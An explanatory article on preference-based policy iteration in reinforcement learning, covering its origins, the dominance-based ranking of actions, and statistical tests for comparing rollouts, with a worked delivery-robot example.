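# Preference-based policy iteration: learning to rank actions from rollouts

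## Why replace numerical rewards with comparisons

Preference-based policy iteration is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. Most reinforcement learning methods need rewards, which are numbers that score each of the agent's actions. Preference-based policy iteration can use comparisons instead. From a given situation, it tries the available actions in simulation, compares the outcomes, and trains a model to rank the actions from most to least promising.

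Weiwei Cheng and Eyke Hüllermeier at Marburg and Johannes Fürnkranz and Sang-Hyeun Park at the Technical University of Darmstadt, both in Germany, developed the method. They presented it in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference, in Athens in September 2011. A longer account with a formal framework, *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012), appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in August 2012. It describes the work as a first step towards joining reinforcement learning with preference learning, a field that builds predictive models from comparisons. In 2013, Fürnkranz and Christian Wirth, also at Darmstadt, published two follow-up algorithms that draw more information from each comparison, in *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for Learning from Preference-based Feedback* and *EPMC*.

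Both the 2011 and the 2012 paper give only Marburg and Darmstadt as affiliations. People often link the method with Paderborn, probably because Hüllermeier later taught there and the university's server hosts a copy of the 2011 paper. According to Paderborn University's *Prof. Dr. Eyke Hüllermeier*, he was a professor at Marburg from 2007 and moved to Paderborn in 2014, after all these papers had appeared.

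### States, policies and rollouts

A small invented example introduces the vocabulary. A robot delivering a parcel to an office is at a junction where it can take a corridor, a ramp or a lift. The ramp gets it to the office in 6 minutes and the lift in 9. The corridor entrance is 1 minute away. Half the time the corridor is clear, and the robot needs another 2 minutes to reach the office. Otherwise a crowd fills the corridor, and the robot needs another 12 minutes if it waits for the crowd to leave, or another 6 if it takes a side passage.

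The robot's situation (at the junction, in front of a clear corridor or a crowd) is the *state*, and the things it can do there are its *actions*. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Suppose the robot starts with a poor policy, which is to take the lift at the junction and wait if there is a crowd.

Acting from a starting state produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). If each action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a), the *return* of the trajectory is the sum

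R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. In the example, the reward is minus the number of minutes an action takes, and γ is 1, so every minute counts the same. The return is then −3 for a trip through the clear corridor and −13 for a trip on which the robot waits for the crowd.

The robot cannot know in advance whether it will meet a crowd, so the same action can lead to different returns. The *Q-function* Q^π(s, a) averages over these returns. It is the expected return of taking action a in state s and then following policy π. At the junction, under the starting policy, taking the corridor has the value ½·(−3) + ½·(−13) = −8. This value depends on the policy as well as the action, because it includes the long wait that the starting policy prescribes.

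*Policy iteration* uses such values to improve the policy. It repeatedly evaluates the current policy and switches to a better action wherever the evaluation reveals one.

| Action at the junction | Expected return in round 1 | Expected return in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | −8 | −5 |
| Ramp | −6 | −6 |
| Lift | −9 | −9 |

In the first round, the ramp comes out best at the junction, and the side passage (−6) beats waiting (−12) in front of a crowd, so the new policy makes both changes. Once the robot no longer waits for crowds, the corridor's value rises to ½·(−3) + ½·(−7) = −5. The policy therefore switches to the corridor in the second round, and nothing changes in the third. The corridor was the best route from the start, but the procedure had to repeat to find it because the original policy dealt so badly with crowds.

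Here one can work out the Q-function by hand, but in most problems of interest the program has to estimate it from *rollouts*. A rollout is a simulated trajectory that takes a chosen first action and then follows the current policy. Averaging the returns of several rollouts for the same action gives an estimate of that action's value. This requires a *resettable simulator*, a model of the environment that the program can start in any state with any action. Fürnkranz and colleagues call the need for such a model a strong prerequisite.

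Estimates from rollouts are noisy. Suppose the program runs four rollouts for the corridor under the starting policy. If at most one of them meets a crowd, the average is −5.5 or better, and the corridor looks better than the ramp even though it is worse under that policy. This happens in 5 cases out of 16. Running more rollouts makes this error less likely but takes longer.

The robot has only a handful of states, but a problem with continuous positions and speeds has far too many to visit them all. The program therefore runs rollouts from a sample of states and trains a model that generalizes the results to the rest. Preference-based policy iteration adopts this scheme from the classification-based policy iteration of Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), but changes what the model learns.

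### The trouble with numerical rewards

Some applications supply a natural numerical reward, such as the minutes a robot takes to make a delivery. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention the time people wait for a lift and the distance a robot covers while learning to walk. In many other applications, somebody has to invent the numbers.

Suppose the robot bumps into someone on one in ten trips through the corridor. Its designer now has to decide how many minutes of travel a collision is equivalent to. With a penalty of 5, the corridor's expected return drops from −5 to −5.5 and it remains the best route. With a penalty of 20, it drops to −7 and the ramp becomes the better route. The preferred route changes at a penalty of 10, and the designer can't tell from the building or the robot whether the right penalty is above or below that. Yet hardly anyone would dispute that a trip without a collision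 is better than an equally long one with a collision.

The papers give examples in which outcomes are easy to rank, but a conventional algorithm also needs numerical values for them. In robot soccer, a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but it is hard to say by how much. In medicine, an earlier study of cancer treatment set the reward for a patient's death at −60, which Fürnkranz and colleagues call rather arbitrary. Wirth (2017), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, adds that badly chosen values can lead to unintended behaviour, whereas preferences don't require anyone to choose a scale.

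A related reason is that a human expert watching an agent is more likely to say that another action would have been better than to put a number on the difference. Annotated chess games already contain many judgements of this kind. Robotics researchers independently ran into the same difficulty. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) write in *APRIL* that an expert working with robot swarms can hardly design a reward function, or even demonstrate the desired behaviour, but can often still rank the robots' attempts. An algorithm that accepts only numbers cannot use such rankings directly.

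Cheng and colleagues also argue that estimating numerical values can waste effort. In a game, looking a few moves ahead may be enough to see that one move is probably better than another, while the exact gain becomes clear only when the game is over. An agent choosing between the two moves only needs to know which is better.

The claim that rewards are often arbitrary seems hard to contest. The claim that comparisons are easier for people is plausible, but neither paper tests it, because in the case studies of 2011 and 2012 a program makes all the comparisons, using the outcomes of simulations. When Wirth later worked with human judgements, he found that noise was the most substantial problem with them. In the summary of *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a German Research Foundation (DFG) project that began in 2026, the researchers still write that preferences let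 experts guide learning with comparatively little cognitive effort.

Comparisons also have a drawback, since they leave out the size of a difference. After the robot's second round of policy iteration, ignoring collisions, the corridor is 3 minutes faster than the ramp on clear days (3 against 6) and 1 minute slower on crowded days (7 against 6). Counting only which route was faster each day gives a draw, although the corridor saves a minute on average. Wirth also acknowledges that numerical feedback carries a great deal of information and that algorithms can maximise it efficiently.

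Another difficulty is that a preference between two long trajectories does not show which of the many decisions in them made the difference. Rollouts partly solve this problem. Two sets of rollouts that begin in the same state and follow the same policy after the first step differ systematically only in their first action, so if one set keeps turning out better, that action is responsible. However, each such comparison covers only one pair of actions in one state.

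### Ranking as a compromise

Accepting comparisons as input doesn't determine what the trained model should produce. Established reinforcement learning methods either learn a numerical value for every action, as Q-learning does, or learn only which action is best in each state, as classification-based policy iteration does. For the robot at the junction in round 2, a model of values would produce −5, −6 and −9, and a classifier would produce "corridor". Cheng and colleagues' model would produce the order corridor, ramp, lift.

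They call this a reasonable compromise, and they have an objection to each of the alternatives. Learning values is, in their view, unnecessarily complex, because an agent can act optimally without knowing exactly what each action is worth. If the lift became so slow that it took 30 minutes, a model of values would have to fit a new number, and the robot's best behaviour would stay exactly the same. Wirth and Fürnkranz, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of 2013, put the idea into a formula. In place of Q(s, a), the method works with a relative value for two actions,

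U(s, a, a′) = 1 if Q(s, a) > Q(s, a′), and 0 otherwise.

Doubling all the rewards would double every Q-value but leave U unchanged. The learner therefore has less to learn, and the designer can express rewards in minutes or seconds without affecting the result.

Learning only the best action, on the other hand, leaves the agent with too little information. If cleaners close the corridor, a model that can only output "corridor" is no help, while a ranking lists the ramp next. A ranking also helps with exploration, which means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best to learn more about them. The agent can start with those ranked near the top, whereas a single recommended action gives no indication of which others are worth trying.

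The objection about exploration was the less well supported of the two at the time. Fürnkranz and colleagues did not build an exploration strategy on the rankings and left this for future work. They also believed that an agent loses little by having a ranking instead of expected values, but said this still needed proper evaluation. The example suggests what the agent might lose. The ramp is 1 minute worse than the corridor and the lift is 4 minutes worse, so a robot that can run only a few experiments should use most of them to check the ramp. The ranking puts the ramp ahead of the lift but doesn't show by how much.

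At the same conference, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) also brought preferences into reinforcement learning. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, they proposed that a robot demonstrate whole policies for an expert to rank, and that the program use these rankings to estimate how good other policies are. Cheng and colleagues instead compare actions within a single state, which gives the learner more local information but requires a resettable simulator, which Akrour and colleagues set out to avoid.

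## From preferences over trajectories to preferences over actions

When every trajectory has a return, one action is better than another if its expected return is higher. Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted a definition that still works when nobody has assigned numbers to outcomes. They start with preferences over whole trajectories, use these to compare policies, and then use that comparison to rank the actions in each state.

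### Outcomes that cannot be compared

The starting point is a relation ⪰ between trajectories, where τ ⪰ τ′ means that τ is at least as good as τ′. Three other relations follow from it:

- strict preference (τ ≻ τ′), if τ ⪰ τ′ holds but τ′ ⪰ τ does not
- indifference (τ ∼ τ′), if both hold
- incomparability (τ ⊥ τ′), if neither holds

Because returns are numbers, they put all trajectories in a *total order*, where any two can be compared. Fürnkranz and colleagues require only a *partial order*, which must be transitive but can leave some pairs incomparable.

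Incomparable pairs arise when an agent has several goals. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot cares about speed and collisions but does not specify how many minutes of delay are as bad as one collision. One trip is then at least as good as another if it is no slower and involves no more collisions. A fast trip with a collision and a slow trip without one are incomparable. They are not equally good, because making the slow trip a few seconds faster would not make it better than the fast one. The 2012 cancer simulation compares patients in the same way.

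Researchers who collect comparisons from people usually discard the pairs that a person cannot decide between. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that these answers are informative because they show where objectives conflict. They let the expert answer "incomparable" and fit a separate score for each objective. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats incomparability sensibly has a convex loss function, so training may get stuck in a poor fit.

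### Comparing policies without averages

A policy can lead from the same starting state to many trajectories, each with some probability, so comparing two policies means comparing two probability distributions over trajectories. Conventional reinforcement learning reduces each trajectory to its return and each distribution to its average return, which requires numerical rewards.

*Stochastic dominance* needs only an order. If the outcomes are totally ordered, a distribution P dominates a distribution P′ if, for every outcome a,

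P(at least as good as a) ≥ P′(at least as good as a).

The robot's policies can be compared by travel time alone. The corridor takes 3 or 7 minutes if the robot avoids crowds by the side passage, and 3 or 13 minutes if it waits. The side passage dominates waiting because it gives at least as good a chance of meeting any time limit. The ramp always takes 6 minutes. With a limit of 3 minutes, the corridor with the side passage has a ½ chance of success and the ramp has none. With a limit of 6 minutes, the ramp is certain to succeed and the corridor's chance is still ½. Neither of these two policies dominates the other, although the corridor is a minute faster on average. Dominance therefore leaves some policies incomparable even when every trajectory has a return.

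For partial orders, Fürnkranz and colleagues adopt a generalization that Massey published in 1987. It uses *increasing sets*, which are sets of trajectories closed under improvement: if a trajectory belongs to the set, so does every trajectory at least as good. Formally, for a set Γ let

Γ↑ = {τ : τ ⪰ τ′ for some τ′ in Γ}.

A set of trajectories Γ is increasing if Γ = Γ↑. P dominates P′ if P(Γ) ≥ P′(Γ) for every Γ in a chosen family of increasing sets. Fürnkranz and colleagues choose the family that consists of the empty set, the set of all trajectories, and, for each trajectory τ, the set {τ}↑ of all trajectories at least as good as τ.

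Their example has four outcomes, A to D, which could be four kinds of trip for the robot:

- A: slow, with a collision (the worst)
- B: fast, with a collision
- C: slow, without a collision
- D: fast, without a collision (the best)

B and C are incomparable. P gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and P′ gives them 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Increasing set | Outcomes in it | Probability under P | Probability under P′ |
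|---|---|---|---|
| At least A | A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 |
| At least B | B, D | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| At least C | C, D | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| At least D | D | 0.5 | 0.1 |

For every outcome, P is at least as likely as P′ to produce that outcome or a better one, so P dominates P′. P produces B less often, but this doesn't count against it because it produces D so much more often.

This relation is transitive for any family of sets, since its definition only compares numbers. Fürnkranz and colleagues write that it is transitive if the family meets two conditions, but these conditions ensure other properties. The first is that the family is *strongly separating*, which means that whenever τ is not at least as good as τ′, some set in the family contains τ′ but not τ. This ensures that certainty of τ dominates certainty of τ′ only if τ ⪰ τ′. The second is that the family is a *determining class*, which means that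 the probabilities of its sets fix the whole distribution. This ensures that two different distributions never dominate each other. The "at least" sets meet both conditions in the example.

The choice of family can still reverse a result. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) compares three families that go back to Massey, using four outcomes ordered in the same way as A to D. Applied to the robot, its example has a steady policy that yields A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and a risky policy that yields A, B and D with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Both have a 0.5 chance of at least B and a 0.3 chance of at least C, but only the risky policy can achieve D, so it dominates under the 2012 definition. However, the steady policy has a 0.8 chance of avoiding A, against 0.5 for the risky one. A second family includes the set {B,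 C, D} and leaves out {D}, so under that family the steady policy dominates. If all increasing sets count, neither does. A designer who avoids choosing numbers must therefore still choose a family, and the trajectory preferences don't determine which one is right.

### Ranking actions layer by layer

Fürnkranz and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy is strictly better, so there can be many optimal policies. An action is optimal in a state if at least one optimal policy takes it there. To rank the remaining actions, they remove all the optimal policies and find the undominated ones among the rest. The actions these policies take are second-best, unless already ranked higher. Repeating this step produces a *Pareto ranking* of the actions, possibly with ties. The same procedure, applied to trajectories instead of policies, ranks the states.

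For the robot at the junction, judged by travel time alone, there are two layers:

| Policy | Travel time in minutes | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, side passage if crowded | 3 or 7 | 1 |
| Ramp | 6 | 1 |
| Corridor, wait if crowded | 3 or 13 | 2 |
| Lift | 9 | 2 |

The corridor and the ramp tie for first place, and the lift comes second. Ranking by average travel time would have put the corridor alone in first place. The tie follows from the definition, so more simulations would not break it.

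The layers also suggest preferences that the comparisons don't support. The ramp is in a higher layer than the corridor with waiting, but neither dominates the other, since waiting still gives an even chance of arriving in 3 minutes. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) ranks outcomes the same way for a planning method, and interprets a better rank only as "no worse".

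### When local comparisons are enough

Policy iteration improves a policy one state at a time. This is safe when policies are compared by expected return, because a policy is optimal if no change of action in any single state would improve it. Fürnkranz and colleagues left open which trajectory preferences offer the same guarantee. They called answering this question a key prerequisite for versions of value iteration and policy iteration that work without numbers.

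With incomparable outcomes, the guarantee can fail. Suppose half of the robot's deliveries go to the first floor and half to the second, and the robot can change its route on each floor:

| Floor | Current route | Alternative route |
|---|---|---|
| First | Always B | C in 80% of trips, D in 20% |
| Second | Always C | B in 80% of trips, D in 20% |

The two routes on each floor are incomparable. On the first floor, for example, the current route is more likely to reach at least B (1 against 0.2) but less likely to reach at least C (0 against 1). If the robot switches routes on both floors, the chance of at least B over all deliveries rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance of at least C rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the chance of D rises from 0 to 0.2. The new policy dominates the old one, but an algorithm that compares routes one floor at a time never switches.

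*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) comes closest to answering the open question. It considers preferences over probability distributions of trajectories. The preferences must be total, meaning that any two distributions can be compared. They must also be *consistent*, meaning that if B is at least as good as A, mixing each with the same third distribution in the same proportion does not reverse the preference. Under these conditions, a policy is optimal if, at every point that any policy could reach, taking a different next action and then following the original policy would be no better. The proof works backwards from the last decision, using consistency to ensure that improving what happens after one chance event cannot make the overall distribution worse.

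The dominance relation of 2012 is consistent, because mixing in a third distribution adds the same amount to both sides of each inequality. But it is not total, and the two-floor example relies on this. Totality alone is not enough either. Colaço Carr and colleagues construct a total preference under which an action is desirable if the trajectory is certain to have begun in a particular way, and undesirable otherwise. No policy is best both at the start, when the agent should plan never to take the action, and after that beginning has occurred, when it should take it.

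Their conditions do not require a numerical reward. For example, a designer could want to minimize the risk of collision and use travel time only to break ties. Any fixed penalty for collisions would misrepresent this preference, because it would let a minute's delay outweigh a small enough reduction in risk. The local test still identifies an optimal policy in this case. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) likewise shows that goals in a strict order of priority can have optimal policies that depend only on the current state.

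These results assume preferences between gambles, which a ranking of trajectories doesn't include. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) give an example with three trajectories in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*. One policy yields the best or the middle trajectory with equal probability, and another yields the best with probability 0.8 and the worst with probability 0.2. If the trajectories are worth 4, 2 and 0, the second policy has the higher expected value, 3.2 compared with 3. If the worst is worth −2 instead, the first policy has the higher expected value, 3 compared with 2.8. Both sets of values give the same ranking of trajectories, so even a complete ranking may not determine which policy is better.

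Drago and colleagues therefore say that one policy dominates another only if it does so for every set of values compatible with the trajectory preferences. Testing this requires checking all increasing sets. For a total order, the check takes time proportional to the number of trajectories. They found no efficient method for partial orders and conjecture that the problem is hard.

That conjecture looks too pessimistic. By a classical result in probability theory, P dominates P′ in this sense exactly when one can turn P′ into P by moving probability only to outcomes that are at least as good. In the example with four outcomes, one can do this by moving 0.1 from A to C, 0.2 from A to D and 0.2 from B to D. Standard maximum-flow algorithms can check whether such moves exist, and their running time is polynomial in the number of trajectories. The larger obstacle is that the number of trajectories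 can grow exponentially with their length.

If the model of the environment is known, a program can also find undominated policies without comparing policies in pairs. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022) proved this for the family of sets used in 2012, in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*. They treated the probability of each "at least" set as a separate objective and showed that the undominated policies are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

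Giving each objective a positive weight combines the objectives into a single reward and makes local comparisons reliable again. In the two-floor example, with equal weights for at least B, at least C and at least D, each alternative route scores 1.4 and each current route scores 1. Comparing one floor at a time now finds both improvements. However, the weights are the kind of numbers the framework was meant to avoid.

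### What the algorithm computes instead

Preference-based policy iteration runs rollouts for two actions and compares their average returns or, if there are no returns, counts how often each action led to the better trajectory and applies a sign test. It doesn't compute the dominance relation or the layers, so Fürnkranz and colleagues considered the open question less relevant to their method. Sampling approximates the formal definitions, but it also changes what the algorithm compares.

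One change is the policy followed after the first action. An action's place in the formal ranking is based on the best policy that includes it, so the corridor gets credit for the side passage. A rollout continues with the current policy, so the corridor gets this credit only once that policy has stopped waiting for crowds.

Counting wins can also rank policies differently from dominance. A distribution that dominates on all increasing sets wins at least as many comparisons as it loses, but dominance on the smaller family of sets from 2012 does not guarantee this. If one trip is drawn independently from each policy, the steady policy has the better trip 40% of the time and the risky policy 34%. The remaining pairs are tied or incomparable. With enough rollouts, the count would favour the steady policy, although the risky one dominates it by the paper's definition.

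Counting can even go round in a circle. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) gives an example with three actions and numerical returns:

| Action | Possible returns | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 (probability 0.2) or 0.01 (0.8) | 0.208 |
| b | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| c | 0.5 (probability 0.6) or 0 (0.4) | 0.3 |

Action b beats a in 80% of comparisons, c beats b in 60%, and a beats c in 52%. No ranking agrees with all three results, but average returns give a clear order. This problem does not arise in a deterministic environment, where each policy leads to only one trajectory from a given start.

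Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, accept such cycles and look for a random mixture of policies that no other policy beats more often than it loses to. Such a mixture always exists. In the example, it chooses a in about 24% of episodes, b in 5% and c in 71%, proportions that a single ranking of the three actions cannot express.

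## How rollouts become comparisons between two actions

Preference-based policy iteration (PBPI) takes most of its procedure for comparing actions from classification-based policy iteration, an older algorithm that runs the same simulations to find a single best action.

### Searching for a single best action

Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning as Classification*, proposed treating a policy as a classifier whose input is a state and whose output label is the action to take there. This let them use standard classifiers, such as support vector machines and neural networks, without fitting a numerical function to the values of states and actions. In a short companion paper, *Approximate Policy Iteration using Large-Margin Classifiers*, they criticize that fitting step because the usual methods minimize the squared error, while the known performance guarantees depend on the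 largest error, and because adding features that describe the state in more detail can make the results worse.

In the version that Fürnkranz and colleagues build on, one round of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a set of *sample states*, the states from which the rollouts will start.
2. In each sample state, run K rollouts for every action and average their returns.
3. Test whether the action with the highest average is significantly better than every other action.
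4. If it is, add the state to the training set, with that action as its label. Otherwise, add nothing.
5. Train a classifier on the training set and use it as the policy in the next round.

The choice of sample states can greatly affect how many are needed. In one of Lagoudakis and Parr's tests, a program had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target a kilometre away. It needed about 5,000 sample states when they drew the states evenly from all possible ones, but as few as 1,000 when they favoured states that the improved policy was likely to visit. PBPI doesn't change this part of the algorithm, and Fürnkranz and colleagues use simple sampling schemes.

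### The cost of a tie

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a junction with two identical ramps and two identical lifts. Either ramp takes 6 minutes on average and either lift takes 9, with random delays. The program runs 20 rollouts for each of the four actions. The ramps are clearly faster than the lifts, but neither ramp is better than the other, so no action passes the test in step 3. The algorithm discards the state and learns nothing from the 80 rollouts. More rollouts would not help, because the ramps are equally fast on average.

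Yet four of the six possible comparisons have a clear result, because each ramp beats each lift. PBPI adds all four to its training set and leaves out the comparisons between the two ramps and between the two lifts. It can also use comparisons between poor actions. If one lift took 12 minutes, PBPI would learn that the other is better, which is useful if both ramps are closed.

A state can be unusable even without a tie for first place, because the best action may be so close to the runner-up that 20 rollouts are too few to separate them. This becomes more likely as the number of actions grows, especially if the actions are different strengths of the same push. The experiments on the pendulum and mountain car problems measured how many states each method could use.

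Cheng and colleagues call the older procedure very wasteful. This is fair for the version above, but less so for the original algorithm, because Lagoudakis and Parr also trained their classifier on negative examples, which mark an action as wrong for a state. When no action was clearly best, they still added negative examples for the clearly bad ones and left the classifier free to choose among the rest. They discarded a state only if all its actions seemed equally good. At the junction with two ramps, their algorithm would have learned to avoid both lifts, which is enough for the robot to act well there.

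Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They chose a version with one label per state because it extends naturally to rankings. Their experiments therefore compare PBPI with a method that discards more information than the original did. Pairwise comparisons still have an advantage over negative examples because they can order the bad actions, but that advantage is smaller than the example of the discarded state suggests.

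Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis (2008) addressed the same waste differently in *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration*. They observed that most of the effort went into states where the actions differed slightly or not at all, and that in other states the algorithm kept simulating long after the best action was obvious. Their method spreads rollouts over a pool of states, running one rollout per action each time it visits a state. It removes a state from the pool once it has identified the best action with confidence, and one variant also drops states that look unlikely to produce a clear best action. This reduced the effort by up to a factor of ten.

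At the junction with the ramps, that variant would save rollouts by giving up early, while PBPI would keep the four comparisons. The two ideas are compatible because, as Fürnkranz and colleagues point out, a search for the best action also produces pairwise comparisons that PBPI could use.

### The preference-based loop

PBPI needs four inputs: a set of sample states, an initial policy (usually random), a maximum number of rounds, and a procedure that compares two actions in a given state under a given policy. Each round has the following steps:

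1. Start with the current policy π and an empty training set.
2. In each sample state s, go through the pairs of actions (a, a′). For each pair, call the comparison procedure to decide whether taking a and then following π is better than taking a′ and then following π.
3. If it is, add the *action preference* a ≻ a′ for state s to the training set. If the procedure finds no clear difference, add nothing.
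4. After the last sample state, train a *label ranker*, a model that takes a state and puts all the actions in order. The new policy takes the action that the ranker puts first.
5. Stop if the policy has converged or the number of rounds has reached the maximum. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the new policy.

The 2012 experiments ran for at most 10 rounds. For the cancer simulation, Fürnkranz and colleagues treated the policy as converged once the difference between two successive policies fell below a threshold. For the pendulum and the mountain car, they also stopped if a policy was good enough for the task or performed worse than the previous one. Some limit is necessary because the label ranker only approximates the comparisons, so successive policies may not keep improving.

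The training set has to start empty in each round because an action preference is valid only for the policy the rollouts followed. In the original robot example, the ramp beat the corridor in the first round and lost to it in the second, so a ranker trained on both rounds would have contradictory data.

Classification-based policy iteration takes a simulator and a discount factor as inputs. PBPI doesn't list either as an input, because only its comparison procedure simulates and evaluates trajectories. One could replace that procedure without changing the rest of the loop. The loop also doesn't have to cover every pair of actions. In annotated chess games, for instance, only a few moves in each position have comments, so Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest going through the available preferences directly.

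They also argue that PBPI's training data takes no more computation to generate than the classifier's. Both methods run K rollouts for every action in a sample state. With 17 actions, the largest number in the experiments, and 20 rollouts per action, that is 340 rollouts per state. Comparing the averages for all 136 pairs of actions then takes PBPI little time relative to the simulations.

This argument requires each action's rollouts to be reused in all of its comparisons. For the cancer simulation, Fürnkranz and colleagues describe generating 10 pairs of trajectories for each pair of actions. The study's four doses form six pairs, so generating new trajectories for every pair would take 120 per state, whereas reusing 10 trajectories per dose would take 40.

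Because the same rollouts are reused in all 16 of an action's comparisons, a lucky set makes the action look too good in every one. The 136 comparisons therefore contain much less evidence than 136 separate experiments would.

PBPI can also save rollouts by comparing only two actions in a state. With K = 20 rollouts per action, 40 rollouts can yield a training example, whereas a classifier needs evidence that one action beats all 16 others.

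### Comparing averages or counting wins

Fürnkranz and colleagues apply a t-test to the average returns on the pendulum and mountain car problems, which have numerical rewards. In the cancer simulation, which has no numerical rewards, they count wins and apply a sign test.

The t-test divides the difference between two averages by the amount of random variation to be expected in it. For two actions a and b with K rollouts each,

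t = (average return of a − average return of b) / (σ·√(2/K)),

where σ² is the mean of the two sample variances. Suppose σ is 2 minutes at the junction with the ramps and lifts. With K = 20, a difference of 3 minutes between a ramp and a lift gives t = 3/0.63 ≈ 4.7. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level requires only about 1.7, so the program records a preference. A difference of 1 minute would give t ≈ 1.6 and leave the pair undecided.

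The *level* of a test is the highest acceptable probability of finding a difference when there is none. Fürnkranz and colleagues tried levels of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. A lower level yields fewer preferences, but a larger share of them are correct.

The sign test pairs each rollout of a with a rollout of b and counts how often each action gives the better trajectory. If neither action has an advantage, each is equally likely to win a pair, as in a fair coin toss. In the cancer simulation, Fürnkranz and colleagues used 10 pairs and a significance level of 0.1. A one-sided test of whether a is better than b then requires a to win at least 8 pairs, because a fair coin gives at least 8 heads in 10 tosses with probability 0.055, and at least 7 with probability 0.172.

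A two-sided test covers differences in either direction, which doubles these probabilities. Eight wins then give 0.109, just above the limit, so an action needs 9. Fürnkranz and colleagues don't say which version they used, but they describe checking whether one action has significantly more wins than the other, which suggests the one-sided version.

The choice between the one-sided and two-sided tests affects how many false preferences enter the training set. PBPI considers each pair in both orders, so with the one-sided test, two equally good actions have an 11% chance of producing a preference. In a state with four equally good actions and independent comparisons for the six pairs, the chance of at least one false preference is about 50% with the one-sided test and about 12% with the two-sided test. Preferring one of two equally good actions does no harm in that state, but the label ranker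 may generalize the false preference to states where the two actions are not equally good.

Some pairs of trajectories have no winner because they are equally good or incomparable. The usual form of the sign test leaves such pairs out, so the number of wins it requires depends on how many pairs remain:

| Pairs with a winner, out of 10 | Wins required, one-sided | Wins required, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
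| 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | No number is enough |

An action can thus win when 4 of its trajectories are better, none are worse and 6 are incomparable. Weng (2017) notes in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* that comparing probabilities of winning treats incomparable outcomes like equally good ones, which he considers a minor issue. But while the designer would have no reason to object to the preferred action if the 6 undecided pairs were ties, each incomparable pair may involve a serious sacrifice on one of the goals.

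Because the sign test ignores the size of each difference, it usually needs more rollouts than a t-test. If the differences follow a normal distribution and the sample is large, a t-test on about 64 pairs is as reliable as a sign test on 100. For some distributions with frequent extreme values, the sign test needs fewer pairs than the t-test. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe the sign test as more conservative. In their preliminary experiments on the pendulum and mountain car problems, it gave qualitatively much the same results as the t-test.

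Using the same random numbers for both rollouts in a pair can also make the comparison more reliable. Suppose one corridor takes 3 minutes when clear and 13 when crowded, each half the time, and another always takes a minute less under the same conditions. If the program simulates the two corridors independently, the faster one wins 75% of the pairs and has a 53% chance of getting the 8 wins it needs. If the rollouts in each pair share random numbers, both corridors are clear or crowded together, and the faster one wins every time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey chapter, describes this technique for comparing policies and says it drastically reduces random variation.

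### When the two tests disagree

The t-test and the sign test can also disagree no matter how many rollouts are used, because the t-test compares average returns and the sign test compares how often each action wins. Suppose action a returns 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, while action b always returns 1. Action a has the higher average return, 4, but b wins 60% of the pairs.

| Rollouts per action | Chance that the t-test prefers a | Chance that the sign test prefers b |
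|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 17% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 76% |

Both columns assume one-sided tests at the 0.1 level. With 10 rollouts per action, the sign test usually finds no preference, so the conflict is easy to miss. With 100 rollouts, the two tests usually give opposite results.

The right answer depends on the purpose. Action a is better if the returns are profits and the agent makes this decision every day, but b is better if two players compete and the higher return wins. Weng similarly argues that counting wins suits competition, and that average returns may be unsuitable if the agent faces a decision only a few times, since they ignore risk.

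As in the example from Drago and colleagues, the order of the outcomes does not determine which option has the higher average. If the best outcome were worth 2 instead of 10, b would have the higher average (1 against 0.8) and would still win 60% of the pairs.

Cheng and colleagues allow for both readings of an action preference. It can mean that a has a higher expected return than b, or that a trajectory starting with a is more likely to be the better one. The second reading can lead to a cycle of preferences, as in the earlier example from the work on finite-time guarantees. There, at least the average returns gave a clear order. In the following example, they don't:

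| Action | Possible returns, each with probability 1/3 | Average return | Beats, with probability 5/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | b |
| b | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | c |
| c | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | a |

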